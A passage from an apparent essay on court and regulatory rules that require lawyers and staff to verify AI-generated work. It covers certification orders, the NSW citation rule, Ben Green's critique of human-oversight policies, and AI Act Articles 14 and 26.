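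Some judges have required lawyers to file a certificate about their use of AI. In 2023 Brantley Starr, a federal judge in Texas, had lawyers certify either that they would not use generative AI to draft filings or that a person would check any AI-drafted text against print reporters or traditional legal databases. The Fifth Circuit Court of Appeals proposed a similar certificate that year but dropped the proposal in 2024.

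Critics of a certificate argue that it repeats what Rule 11 already requires and adds a form to every filing, including those by careful lawyers. Supporters argue that it reminds lawyers of the requirement when they file. Skitka's results support the critics, because telling participants that they must verify each instruction did not significantly reduce their errors. A lawyer can also sign both the certificate and the brief without reading them.

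The Supreme Court of New South Wales, in Australia, has had a more specific rule since February 2025. A lawyer who uses generative AI for written submissions must verify in the document that every citation exists, is accurate and is relevant to the case, and may not rely on generative AI alone to do so. The three requirements for citations roughly match the protocol's checks on existence, quotation and support. A court could go further and require a link to each decision in a public database, which a judge's clerk could open in seconds.

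### Whether a duty to check gives people the means

In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green reviewed 41 policies and argued that people are mostly unable to provide the oversight these policies require. The policies may even do harm by lending legitimacy to faulty software and shifting blame to the person overseeing it. A caseworker with 80 files a day and no access to the original records cannot catch many errors, even if she is legally required to check. Green proposes that agencies first show that a system is suitable and that people can oversee it in practice.

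Article 14 of the AI Act makes the provider partly responsible for oversight. The provider must build it into the system or specify what the user has to do. Article 26 requires organisations that use high-risk systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. An employee who lacks these can cite the law when asking for them. However, the Act doesn't set a minimum time per case, so an employer could train its staff well and still give them too many files.

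Green's objection is strongest where people lack the time to exercise the judgement that checking needs, or lack the necessary information. It is weaker for citations. Feldman's brief cited 60 decisions, and at two minutes each he could have checked in two hours whether they existed. Reading them all at half an hour each would have taken 30 hours, which is a burden for a lawyer working alone, but a lawyer who cites decisions in a brief implies that he has read them.
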